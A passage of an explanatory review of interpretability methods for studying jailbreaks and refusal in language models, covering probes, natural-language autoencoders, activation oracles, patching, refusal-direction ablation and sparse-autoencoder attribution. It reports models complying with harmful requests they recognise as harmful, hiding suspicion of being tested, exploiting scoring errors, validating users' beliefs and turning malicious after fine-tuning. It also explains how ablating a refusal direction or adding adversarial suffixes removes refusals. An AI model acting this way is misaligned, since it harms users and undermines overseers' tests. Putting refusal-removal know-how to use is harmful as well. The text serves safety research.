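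Jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stayed high with some of them. In those cases the model represented the request as harmful but still complied. This suggested a detector that classifies requests by the harmfulness signal alone. On Qwen2, the detector caught 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content. Performance on harmless requests matters too, because a detector that flagged everything would catch every jailbreak. The detector was particularly good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

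Researchers still disagree about whether jailbreaks usually work this way. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, review several studies in which jailbreaks succeed by making the model represent the request as less harmful. They also cite an earlier study in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Part of the disagreement may come from the probes. A probe built only from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, like the first probe in the table, will give a lower score when refusal falls, even if the model still recognizes the harm. The studies also use different attacks and models, so both accounts may be right about different jailbreaks.

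*HARC* (2026) also reports separate harmfulness and refusal directions, in five model families. It extends the measurement to the tokens of the reply, on the hypothesis that a model may still represent harm while it is writing a harmful answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverged most in the late layers.

In the invented role-play example, an investigator would measure both signals with and without the character. If the harmfulness signal stays level and the refusal signal drops, the character is probably affecting how the model responds to the harm. If both drop, the character is probably affecting whether the model recognizes the harm.

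### Testing a probe on unfamiliar attacks

Researchers can also train a probe to predict directly whether a jailbreak will work. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, combined 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods to produce 10,800 jailbreak attempts. They ran these on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and another model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. For each model, they balanced the data so that half the attempts were successes. They then trained three types of probe on the activation of the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers: a logistic probe, a neural network with eight hidden units, and a small transformer.

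On held-out prompts that used familiar attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Whether an attack will succeed is therefore partly predictable before the model generates any text.

The researchers then took the ten most successful attack methods, left one out of training at a time, and tested the probes on the omitted method. The average accuracy of the logistic probes fell to 41% for Qwen, 47% for Gemma, 62% and 64% for the two Llamas, and 79% for Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. The small neural networks did no better overall, averaging between 51% and 74%.

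Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, although they allow that a universal feature may exist that their probes could not find. Alternatively, because some attack methods succeed far more often than others, a probe could score well on familiar methods by identifying the method and predicting its usual outcome. Such a probe would have no basis for predicting the outcome of an unfamiliar method, and could do worse than chance if a successful new attack resembled one that usually fails. Under either explanation, 80% accuracy on familiar attacks does not mean that the probe has identified why jailbreaks work.

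### Natural-language autoencoders

Probes answer only the question they were built for. An investigator who has no hypothesis yet can use a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. It consists of two language models, both copies of the one under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

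FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation. The fraction is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always equals the average.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. They train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation, and continue training the reconstructor at the same time. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

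This objective rewards informative descriptions but does not require them to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a code that people cannot read. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly less accurate. False statements are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements about a text's theme were more often right than statements about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text, so the same patterns may not hold for claims about what a model was "thinking".

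NLAs can provide some evidence of a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, which is hard to isolate by editing inputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of many Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts and marked a transcript if any description referred to a test. They marked 4% of ordinary coding sessions, or two sessions, both about designing evaluations. The share exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged. In the blackmail scenario, however, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply. A low share is therefore not reassuring, and the measure is better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model suspects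 a test.

### Activation oracles and the template lens

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a question about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a statement is true. After the oracle's second layer they add the activation under study, *v*, to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

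h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added part the same length as *h*, so that activations from different layers arrive at a comparable strength.

The training data contain about a million examples with known answers. In these, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model was following, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or reconstructs the words just before or after the activation. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model. One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

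An oracle can guess, because the question suggests what kind of answer to give. It may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as anyone reading the transcript could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced vague and invented answers by using better training questions and activations from several layers, but their oracles still frequently give invented details. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but this left an answer for only 19.4% of the cases. Yes-or-no accuracy can also be misleading when an oracle has a default answer. One oracle was right only 50% of the time about whether a model was flattering its user, as if guessing, because it said "no" by default.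 The relative probability it gave to "yes" still ranked a flattering case above a non-flattering one 83% of the time.

For each word, the template lens measures how closely a new activation resembles the average activation found just before that word in a large body of text. If an activation closely resembles those that usually precede "fake", it probably encodes something related to fakeness. No language model writes the lens's output, so there is no risk of a made-up explanation, but a reader can't tell from a single word what is supposed to be fake. Anthropic used the lens alongside NLAs on the transcripts of its security incidents and treats agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that a concept was encoded, since they are unlikely to produce the same error. The Jacobian lens, described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, also gives results word by word, but it measures how an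 activation affects the chance that the model will say the word later.

### Choosing a read-out

A probe is the best choice when the investigator can name the property in advance and has labelled examples. It takes almost no compute to run, so a developer can apply it to every token a model produces. Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training on narrow classification tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. Oracles are more useful for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, and they answer these better with activations from many tokens than from one. On that question, an oracle's average score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only the final one, which put it ahead of a model that had read the text.

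An NLA suits the early stage of an investigation, when nobody knows what to ask. For the English prompt that drew a Russian reply, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this is stronger evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked about Russian, because nobody had asked the NLA about Russian. However, an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The template lens is mainly useful as a low-compute check on a concept that has already appeared in an NLA's descriptions.

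### Information that is present but not used

The most common mistake with all these tools is to assume that information in an activation must have influenced the behaviour. For example, a probe that accurately identifies the language of a prompt would not show that the language caused a harmful answer.

In the invented example, suppose the later layers refuse whenever the second number is above 2.5, regardless of the first. All eight prompts in the table fit this rule. A probe can read harm from the activations perfectly, yet harm at this point in the network has no effect on the reply. The investigator can discover this by changing one number at a time. The jailbroken prompt at (4, 0) still gets an answer if its first number becomes 0 or 10, but gets a refusal if its second number becomes 4.

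The test works only if the intervention changes harm without also changing refusal. Suppose the investigator instead pushes the activation along the second probe's direction, (3.5, 1). Three steps move it from (4, 0) to (14.5, 3), and the model refuses. The direction's small refusal component caused the refusal, although it looks as if harm did. One warning sign is that the harm value of 14.5 is far outside the range of 0 to 6 in the original prompts.

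Kirch and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their probes. They shifted activations in the middle layer until the probe predicted success or failure, then measured how often the models complied with 100 plain harmful requests. Without any shift, the five models complied 21% of the time on average. Shifts guided by the small neural network probes raised this to 41% or lowered it to 4.8%, while shifts guided by the logistic probes moved it only to 27.8% or 15.2%. The probes evidently detect something that can affect compliance. But the requests contained no jailbreak, so the result does not show that real jailbreaks succeed in the same way.

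An investigator can run a similar test with an NLA by editing its description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's description did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at a single token. Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than when they added a random direction of the same kind. They needed this control because almost any disturbance might have broken the habit of giving even numbers. That habit was fragile, however, and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

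Without such a test, a description rarely identifies a cause. In the CHIVE experiments with prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, NLA descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

The opposite mistake is to treat a concept as absent because a tool did not find it. Anthropic trained one model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned those errors as a known phenomenon. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits that resulted, but not the idea that connected them.

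## Testing causes by patching, ablation and steering

A probe may read information that the network does not use, so investigators test causes by changing what the network computes during a run. Patching replaces an activation with the matching one from another run. Ablation removes a component or direction, or sets it to its average value. Steering, as in the earlier experiments, adds or subtracts a direction.

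### Patching a refused request into its jailbreak

Suppose again that a model refuses a plain request but answers it as role-play. The two runs diverge somewhere inside the network, and patching helps to find where the divergence affects the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The investigator runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by the saved one and checks how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for each layer and token shows where the network handles the landmark.

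For the jailbreak, the investigator saves activations from the plain request and inserts them into the role-play run. The role-play prompt is longer, so it isn't obvious which tokens match. Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip tokens of the plain request until it is as long as the jailbreak, then pair the two in order. This pairing is arbitrary, although they got similar results with other schemes. The tokens that the chat format adds after the user's message are identical in both prompts, so they pair exactly. They are a good place to start because the decision to refuse seems to form there.

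The investigator also needs a metric. Before a network computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A simple refusal score is the logit of a word that opens a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the logit of a word that opens an answer, such as "Sure". Suppose this score is +4 for the plain request, −2 for the role-play and +1 for the role-play after a patch at one layer. The share of the original behaviour restored is

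(patched − jailbreak) / (original − jailbreak) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 50%

A different metric can change this result considerably. If "Sorry" and "Sure" were the only options, the three scores would correspond to refusal probabilities of 98%, 12% and 73%, and the patch would have restored 71% of the gap. If the investigator measured only which word was more likely, the patch would have restored the whole gap. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference in logits most, because each component adds to the logits more or less directly. Probabilities are harder to interpret because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

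A logit difference can still mislead when a patch damages the model. If the damage makes both words equally likely, the refusal score rises from −2 to 0 and the formula gives 33% restored, even though the model may be producing nonsense. Checking the two logits separately and having the model write full replies both help reveal this. Full replies also show when the model opens with an apology and then complies.

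Patching finds only components that respond to a difference between the two prompts. The plain request and the role-play differ in several ways besides the character, and any of these could be the reason a patch succeeds. The edited prompt that keeps the fictional setting but drops the character is a better source of activations, because the character is almost the only difference between it and the jailbreak.

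Investigators usually patch whole activations first and then move to smaller parts. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which contains the neurons. The attention block is divided into units called heads. A variant called path patching lets the change reach only one later component, so an investigator can tell whether a head affects the refusal directly or through another head.

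### Necessary and sufficient causes

Copying an activation from the refused run into the jailbreak tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the refusal. Copying the jailbreak's activation into the refused run tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary for the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

Suppose component A responds to harmful content, component B responds to signs that the request is real rather than fictional, and the jailbreak switches both off. The result of patching A alone depends on how later layers combine the two:

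| Rule in later layers | Restore A in the jailbreak | Switch off A in the refused run |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if A and B are both on | Model still answers | Model answers |
| Refuse if either A or B is on | Model refuses | Model still refuses |

Under the "both" rule, an investigator who only tried to restore the refusal would wrongly conclude that A was irrelevant. The same would happen under the "either" rule if the investigator only tried to break the refusal. Running both tests avoids this error.

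A patch that restores the refusal may also be far from where the problem began. An activation in a late layer reflects everything that earlier layers computed, so replacing it carries over the results of all that computation. In the extreme case, replacing the last token's final activation restores 100% of the refusal, because that activation determines the next word. Such a result shows that the difference between the prompts passes through that point. To find where that difference arises, the investigator has to work backwards through earlier layers and tokens.

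### Ablation and steering

Ablation does not require a second prompt. The investigator replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks whether the model still refuses. This removes everything the component contributes, including contributions unrelated to harm. For example, a head that helps the model parse English would appear important for refusing English requests. Zeros are also a problem because the component may never output them in ordinary use. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that zero ablation creates abnormal activations by design, and suggests using it when no contrasting prompt is available.

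With steering, the investigator chooses the strength of the intervention. If steering succeeds, it shows that a concept can produce a behaviour, but not that it did so in the transcript under investigation, because the concept may have been weak or absent in that run. Kumar and Ahuja chose patching over steering for LOCA, a method for explaining individual jailbreaks, partly because patched values come from a real run and are more likely to stay within the model's normal range.

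### One refusal direction or several

The best-known application of these methods to refusal is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found one direction that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Ablating it made the models answer harmful requests that they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Scores on most tests of general ability barely changed after the ablation, so the loss of refusal did not come from general damage to the models.

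These results suggested that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. But in the same paper, ablating it in three Llama 2 models with their default safety instructions led to harmful answers on only 4 to 23% of requests, so something else must also have supported refusal in those models. Arditi and colleagues also noted that their "refusal direction" might instead represent harm or danger. Later work on separate representations of harm and refusal took up this distinction.

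They then used the refusal direction to study adversarial suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text that attackers find by automated search and append to a request. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, they ran 128 harmful requests alone, with one such suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations lay far along the refusal direction both for the requests alone and for those with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction contributed much less, and their attention shifted from the request to the suffix.

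This is a plausible account of how the suffix worked, and the random suffix is a good control. But the evidence about the heads comes only from observing them. A direct test would be to copy their outputs from the random-suffix run into the adversarial run and check whether the model then refused. Arditi and colleagues also note that they examined only one suffix in one model.

Other attacks may well work differently. In *SoK*, a survey of causal research on jailbreaks that includes new experiments, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) replaced the tokens of successful attacks one at a time with padding. Depending on the model, 70 to 76% of attacks with machine-optimized suffixes failed after at least one of these replacements, compared with 28 to 36% of attacks written in fluent prose. The explanation that a few tokens draw attention away from the request therefore fits the suffix attacks better than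 the prose attacks.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) revised the claim that only one direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for directions by their effect on behaviour, whereas Arditi and colleagues had computed theirs from average activations. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cone-shaped regions of up to five dimensions in which the directions generally controlled refusal, although the weakest directions became less effective as the cones gained dimensions.

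A cone of refusal directions does not show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because the directions might all affect the same one. Even perpendicular directions may not correspond to separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations in later layers also moved less far along the other, because the layers in between had mixed the two. They therefore proposed a stricter test, in which ablating either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer.

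Several directions came close to meeting this standard. Each new direction had less effect than those before it, but in Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had more effect than ablating one. This suggests that they contribute to refusal in partly different ways. However, the researchers optimized all the directions towards the same sample answers, so the search may have missed other mechanisms.

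*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, too vague, or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and directions for similar kinds tended to cluster. Yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper proposes that all refusals share a core of features, while other features determine the style of a particular refusal. On this view, the 2024 result was roughly right about whether a model refuses but missed differences in how it refuses.

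A more practical limitation of using the refusal direction to explain a jailbreak is that finding that the role-play prompt lowered the refusal signal adds little to the observation that the model did not refuse. The investigator still can't tell whether a librarian role would work as well as a villain role. To predict that, they have to find what in the prompt lowered the signal and which earlier components it acted through.

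### Where in the network refusal fails

Studies that try to locate the failure by layer have reached apparently opposite conclusions. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, place it in late layers, mainly in MLP blocks. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that differed in a few words, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and the same request about a cake. They then copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and measured

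indirect effect = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(patched) − P(harmless)|

Each *P* is the set of probabilities for the next token, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. The effect is positive if the patch makes the model's predictions more like those for the harmless prompt. In six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in late layers and negative in the last layer. In the late layers, MLP blocks had the largest positive effects, while most attention blocks had almost none.

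This effect probably does not measure harmful generation. A safety-trained model refuses the bomb request and answers the cake request, so a patch that makes the first run resemble the second may be removing a refusal. A positive effect would then locate the refusal rather than the harm. The effect may also reflect the change of topic, since late layers help to choose the next word. The same broad pattern appeared in base models, which have had little or no training to refuse. In one example with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, patching at two of the late layers changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither token looks like the start of a refusal or an answer.

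The layer results are also hard to reconcile with the procedure as Ganguli and Moraffah describe it. If a patch replaced the activation of every token at one layer, all later computation would be identical to the harmless run, so patching any layer, including the middle ones and the last, would have the full effect. Some layers did not show the full effect, so presumably either the patch replaced less than the description implies or the tokens of the paired prompts did not line up.

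Zhao, Li and Sun place safety mechanisms in early-to-middle layers, roughly layers 2 to 12. They removed runs of consecutive layers while the model processed harmful requests, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the full answer was harmful. For 91 to 93% of requests, at least one removal turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the runs that had this effect were mostly early.

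| | Ganguli and Moraffah | Zhao, Li and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Copy activations from a harmless prompt | Remove consecutive layers |
| Measurement | Probabilities of the next token | Whether the full answer is harmful |
| Location | Late layers, mainly MLP blocks | Early-to-middle layers |

The two papers measure different things, and both could be right. Early layers may detect the harm, and late layers may use that information to produce the words of a refusal. Removing the early layers would deprive the late layers of that information, while patching the late layers would change the result just before it reached the output. Ganguli and Moraffah describe early layers as computing the context that later layers use.

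Which layers seem to matter also depends on the intervention within the survey's own experiments. Zhao, Li and Sun steered Llama 2 away from refusal and got harmful answers to 66.8% of requests when they steered only early layers, 58.4% with middle layers and 54.8% with late layers. Those differences are much smaller than the layer-removal results would suggest. Full answers are better evidence about jailbreaks than next-token probabilities, but removing whole layers is crude and disrupts much more than safety. A fair comparison would apply both interventions to the same prompts and score both by the full answer.

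### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can change an activation to a value that no ordinary prompt produces. Later layers have never processed such a value, so their response is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Steering is especially prone to this problem because the investigator chooses how large the change is. Patching can also cause it by combining parts of two runs that would never occur together.

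The changed activation should stay within the range found on ordinary prompts, as in the invented probe example. The effect should also grow steadily with the size of the change. A sudden jump when the change is large suggests that the model is breaking down. The random-direction control that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used is also useful here.

Ablation may also hurt performance on unrelated tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction computed from averages, and the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 61.1 to 52.8. When they ablated a direction optimized to limit side effects, the score fell only to 56.7. The averaged direction therefore affected more than refusal, but some of the loss may be hard to avoid because TruthfulQA includes questions on topics that models often treat cautiously, such as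 conspiracies and stereotypes.

### Backup components

Removing a component may have little effect because other components compensate for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention block with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later block contributed to the score of the most likely answer. In some cases, a later attention block increased its contribution. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered that score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

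Suppose a head adds 3 points to the refusal score, but later components restore 70% of that when the head is ablated. The score then drops by only 0.9, and an investigator might dismiss the head as unimportant. To detect the compensation, the investigator first calculates how much the head's output adds to the score in the normal run. If ablation lowers the score by much less, the investigator measures every later component with and without the head to find which ones changed.

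The compensation is too irregular to correct for with a fixed multiplier. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families on text like the models' training data. The amount of repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for what the ablation removed. In such a case, ablating a head that supports refusal would make the model refuse more strongly.

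As with backup causes in a prompt, the remedy is to remove several causes at once. Zhao, Li and Sun switched off the neurons in Llama 2 that seemed most important for safety. The model gave harmful answers to 10.8% of requests when they did this in early layers, 8.0% in middle layers and 0.4% in late layers, but 46.8% when they did it in all layers at once. The three groups left out about a third of the layers, which may explain part of the gap, but the rest of the gap suggests that neurons in different parts of the network can support the same refusal.

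### Dormant pathways

Patching along a single direction, instead of replacing the whole activation, can change the output through a pathway that neither original run used. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this in 2023 as an interpretability illusion. This happens when the direction combines a part that differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the output with a part that could affect the output but is the same for both prompts.

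Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 4 for the original request, which the model refuses, and 0 for the jailbreak, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for both, but later layers would make the model refuse if it rose above 1. The model refuses the original request because of something elsewhere in the network.

| | First number (ignored later) | Second number (refuse if above 1) |
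|---|---|---|
| Refused request | 4 | 0 |
| Jailbreak | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak patched along the diagonal | 2 | 2 |
| Jailbreak with the whole activation replaced | 4 | 0 |

The investigator patches along the diagonal direction, which weights both numbers equally. The refused request lies further along this direction than the jailbreak, so the patch moves the jailbreak from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The second number is now above 1, which activates a pathway that was dormant in both original runs and makes the model refuse. The investigator could wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction carries the cause of the original refusal.

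Replacing the whole activation exposes the error. This transfers everything the diagonal patch did and more, but the jailbreak still works because the second number stays at 0. It is therefore a warning sign when patching one direction has more effect than replacing the entire activation. The investigator can also remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patch only the rest. If the direction were a genuine cause, this patch would still have an effect. Here it changes nothing, because the second number is the same in both runs.

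Directions found by searching for a strong effect need this check most, because the search may select dormant pathways as readily as active ones. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by testing whether text alone could suppress one of their independent refusal directions. They found suffixes that did so and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. Some inputs can therefore suppress the direction, but it is still unknown whether ordinary jailbreaks such as role-play work through it.

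---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I left out the emotion-concept experiments (blackmail and reward hacking). The researcher's note records that a tool refused the paper and said not to seek it elsewhere, and that the Anthropic post was opened after that refusal. I could not check whether the refusal covers the post, so I did not use it. If it does not, the experiments belong under "Ablation and steering". No page on Makelov et al. was supplied either, so that passage rests on general knowledge and needs checking against the paper.*

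## Tracing which internal features contributed

Patching or ablating components one at a time is manageable for a few hundred attention heads but far too slow for the finer parts that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides. An SAE is a network that learns to split each activation into a few active parts, drawn from a very large set. Researchers call these parts latents or features, and can often interpret one by reading the texts on which it is most active. Each latent has its own direction, and adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by how active the latent is, approximately rebuilds the original activation.

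OpenAI's researchers typically use an SAE with about 2 million latents. Ablating each one on 70 replies would take about 140 million runs of the model. They instead use attribution, which estimates every latent's effect at once, and then test only the highest-ranked latents by steering.

### The attribution formula

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) derives the estimate from mean ablation. Let *a* be the activation at one token of the prompt, *ā* the average activation over many prompts, and *d* a unit vector in the latent's direction. The activation's component along *d* is *a · d*. Mean ablation replaces this component with its average, *ā · d*, which changes it by −(*a* − *ā*) · *d*.

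The investigator wants to know how this move would affect the loss *L* on a particular completion, meaning the text the model wrote after the prompt. The loss is minus the logarithm of the completion's probability. If ablating a latent raises the loss, the completion has become less likely, so the latent had been supporting it. The gradient *g* lists how fast the loss changes as each number in the activation changes, and *g · d* is the rate of change along the latent's direction. Multiplying the rate by the distance moved gives

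ΔL ≈ −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

A single backward pass, which works back through the network from the loss, gives *g* at every token. Scoring a latent then takes only two multiplications of lists of numbers, with no further runs of the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average each latent's score over the tokens of the prompt.

Suppose that for a bad completion, (*a* − *ā*) · *d* is 2 and *g · d* is −0.4. The score is then −(−0.4)(2) = 0.8. If the estimate is right, ablating the latent would cut the completion's probability to about 45% of its previous value (e^−0.8 ≈ 0.45).

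However, the latent might support any fluent answer. To check, the investigator scores a good completion that the model wrote for the same prompt. The distance is still 2 because the prompt is the same, but the gradient differs. If *g · d* is now +0.1, the score is −0.2, so ablation would make the good completion slightly more likely. The difference between the scores is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. The table compares this latent with three others.

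| Latent | (a − ā) · d | g · d, bad | g · d, good | Score, bad | Score, good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the bad completion | 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Supports any completion | 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| At its average level | 0 | −3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakened safeguard | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

The latent at its average level has the steepest gradient, so steering with it could easily produce the bad completion. Its score is zero because it was no more active than usual. Dupre la Tour and Mossing stress that gradients identify latents that could cause a completion, while attribution identifies those that contributed to it. The last latent normally prevents the failure but was less active than usual, so the formula gives it the same score as a latent that promotes the failure.

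The subtraction works only for prompts that sometimes lead to good behaviour. If the model fails every time, the investigator has to supply a good completion from elsewhere, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing think attribution works best on text the model wrote itself. The scores estimate which parts of the model's processing of the prompt made the bad completion relatively likely. They don't show why one sample went wrong and another did not, because both completions followed the same prompt and the difference came from random sampling.

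### Persona latents and the earlier method

OpenAI's researchers first chose latents by comparing two versions of a model, and later used attribution. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a failure in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it behave maliciously in others. For example, after fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

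"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had risen. It then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten latents was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other latents responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they are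 likely to give such advice. The model would then also pick up those characters' other habits.

Steering supports the claim that these latents affect misalignment, but it does not test the claim about training. Some evidence for the training claim is that the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, even though the models still showed no misalignment on the 44 prompts. Its activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

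Ranking latents by how much their activation rose misses any that contributed to a failure by weakening. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the latents whose activation had fallen. The one that fell most was normally active at the start of a chat reply and on clear, practical explanations. Restoring this "assistant persona" latent brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But many of the latents that best reduced misalignment when restored produced little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. These latents seem to protect against misalignment, although losing one of them is not enough to cause it.

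### Two failures with the same leading latent

The earlier method also needs a version of the model without the failure, and the latents that changed most in training may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested whether attribution does better. Their first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable completions, each pair from the same prompt. They then selected the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution, as well as the 100 whose activation differed most between this model and an aligned one.

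They then steered with each latent, suppressing it in the misaligned model or strengthening it in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the new completions. More of the latents selected by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second study of 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

The same latent ranked first on both attribution lists. It was most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and the words most closely associated with it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increase for each behaviour among the listed latents.

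These failures may share a cause, which a developer who had filed them under separate categories would want to know. But the two percentages come from strengthening the latent in a different, aligned model. This steering produced aggressive and often violent text, which a grader would probably mark as misaligned regardless of what caused the original failures. Suppressing a latent in the failing model is a more direct test, and many of the latents on the attribution lists passed it.

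Outside OpenAI, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared attribution with activation-based rankings in four open-weight models, using simple tasks such as recalling a country's language. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent that one activation-based method ranked first had almost no effect. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 35% to 40%.

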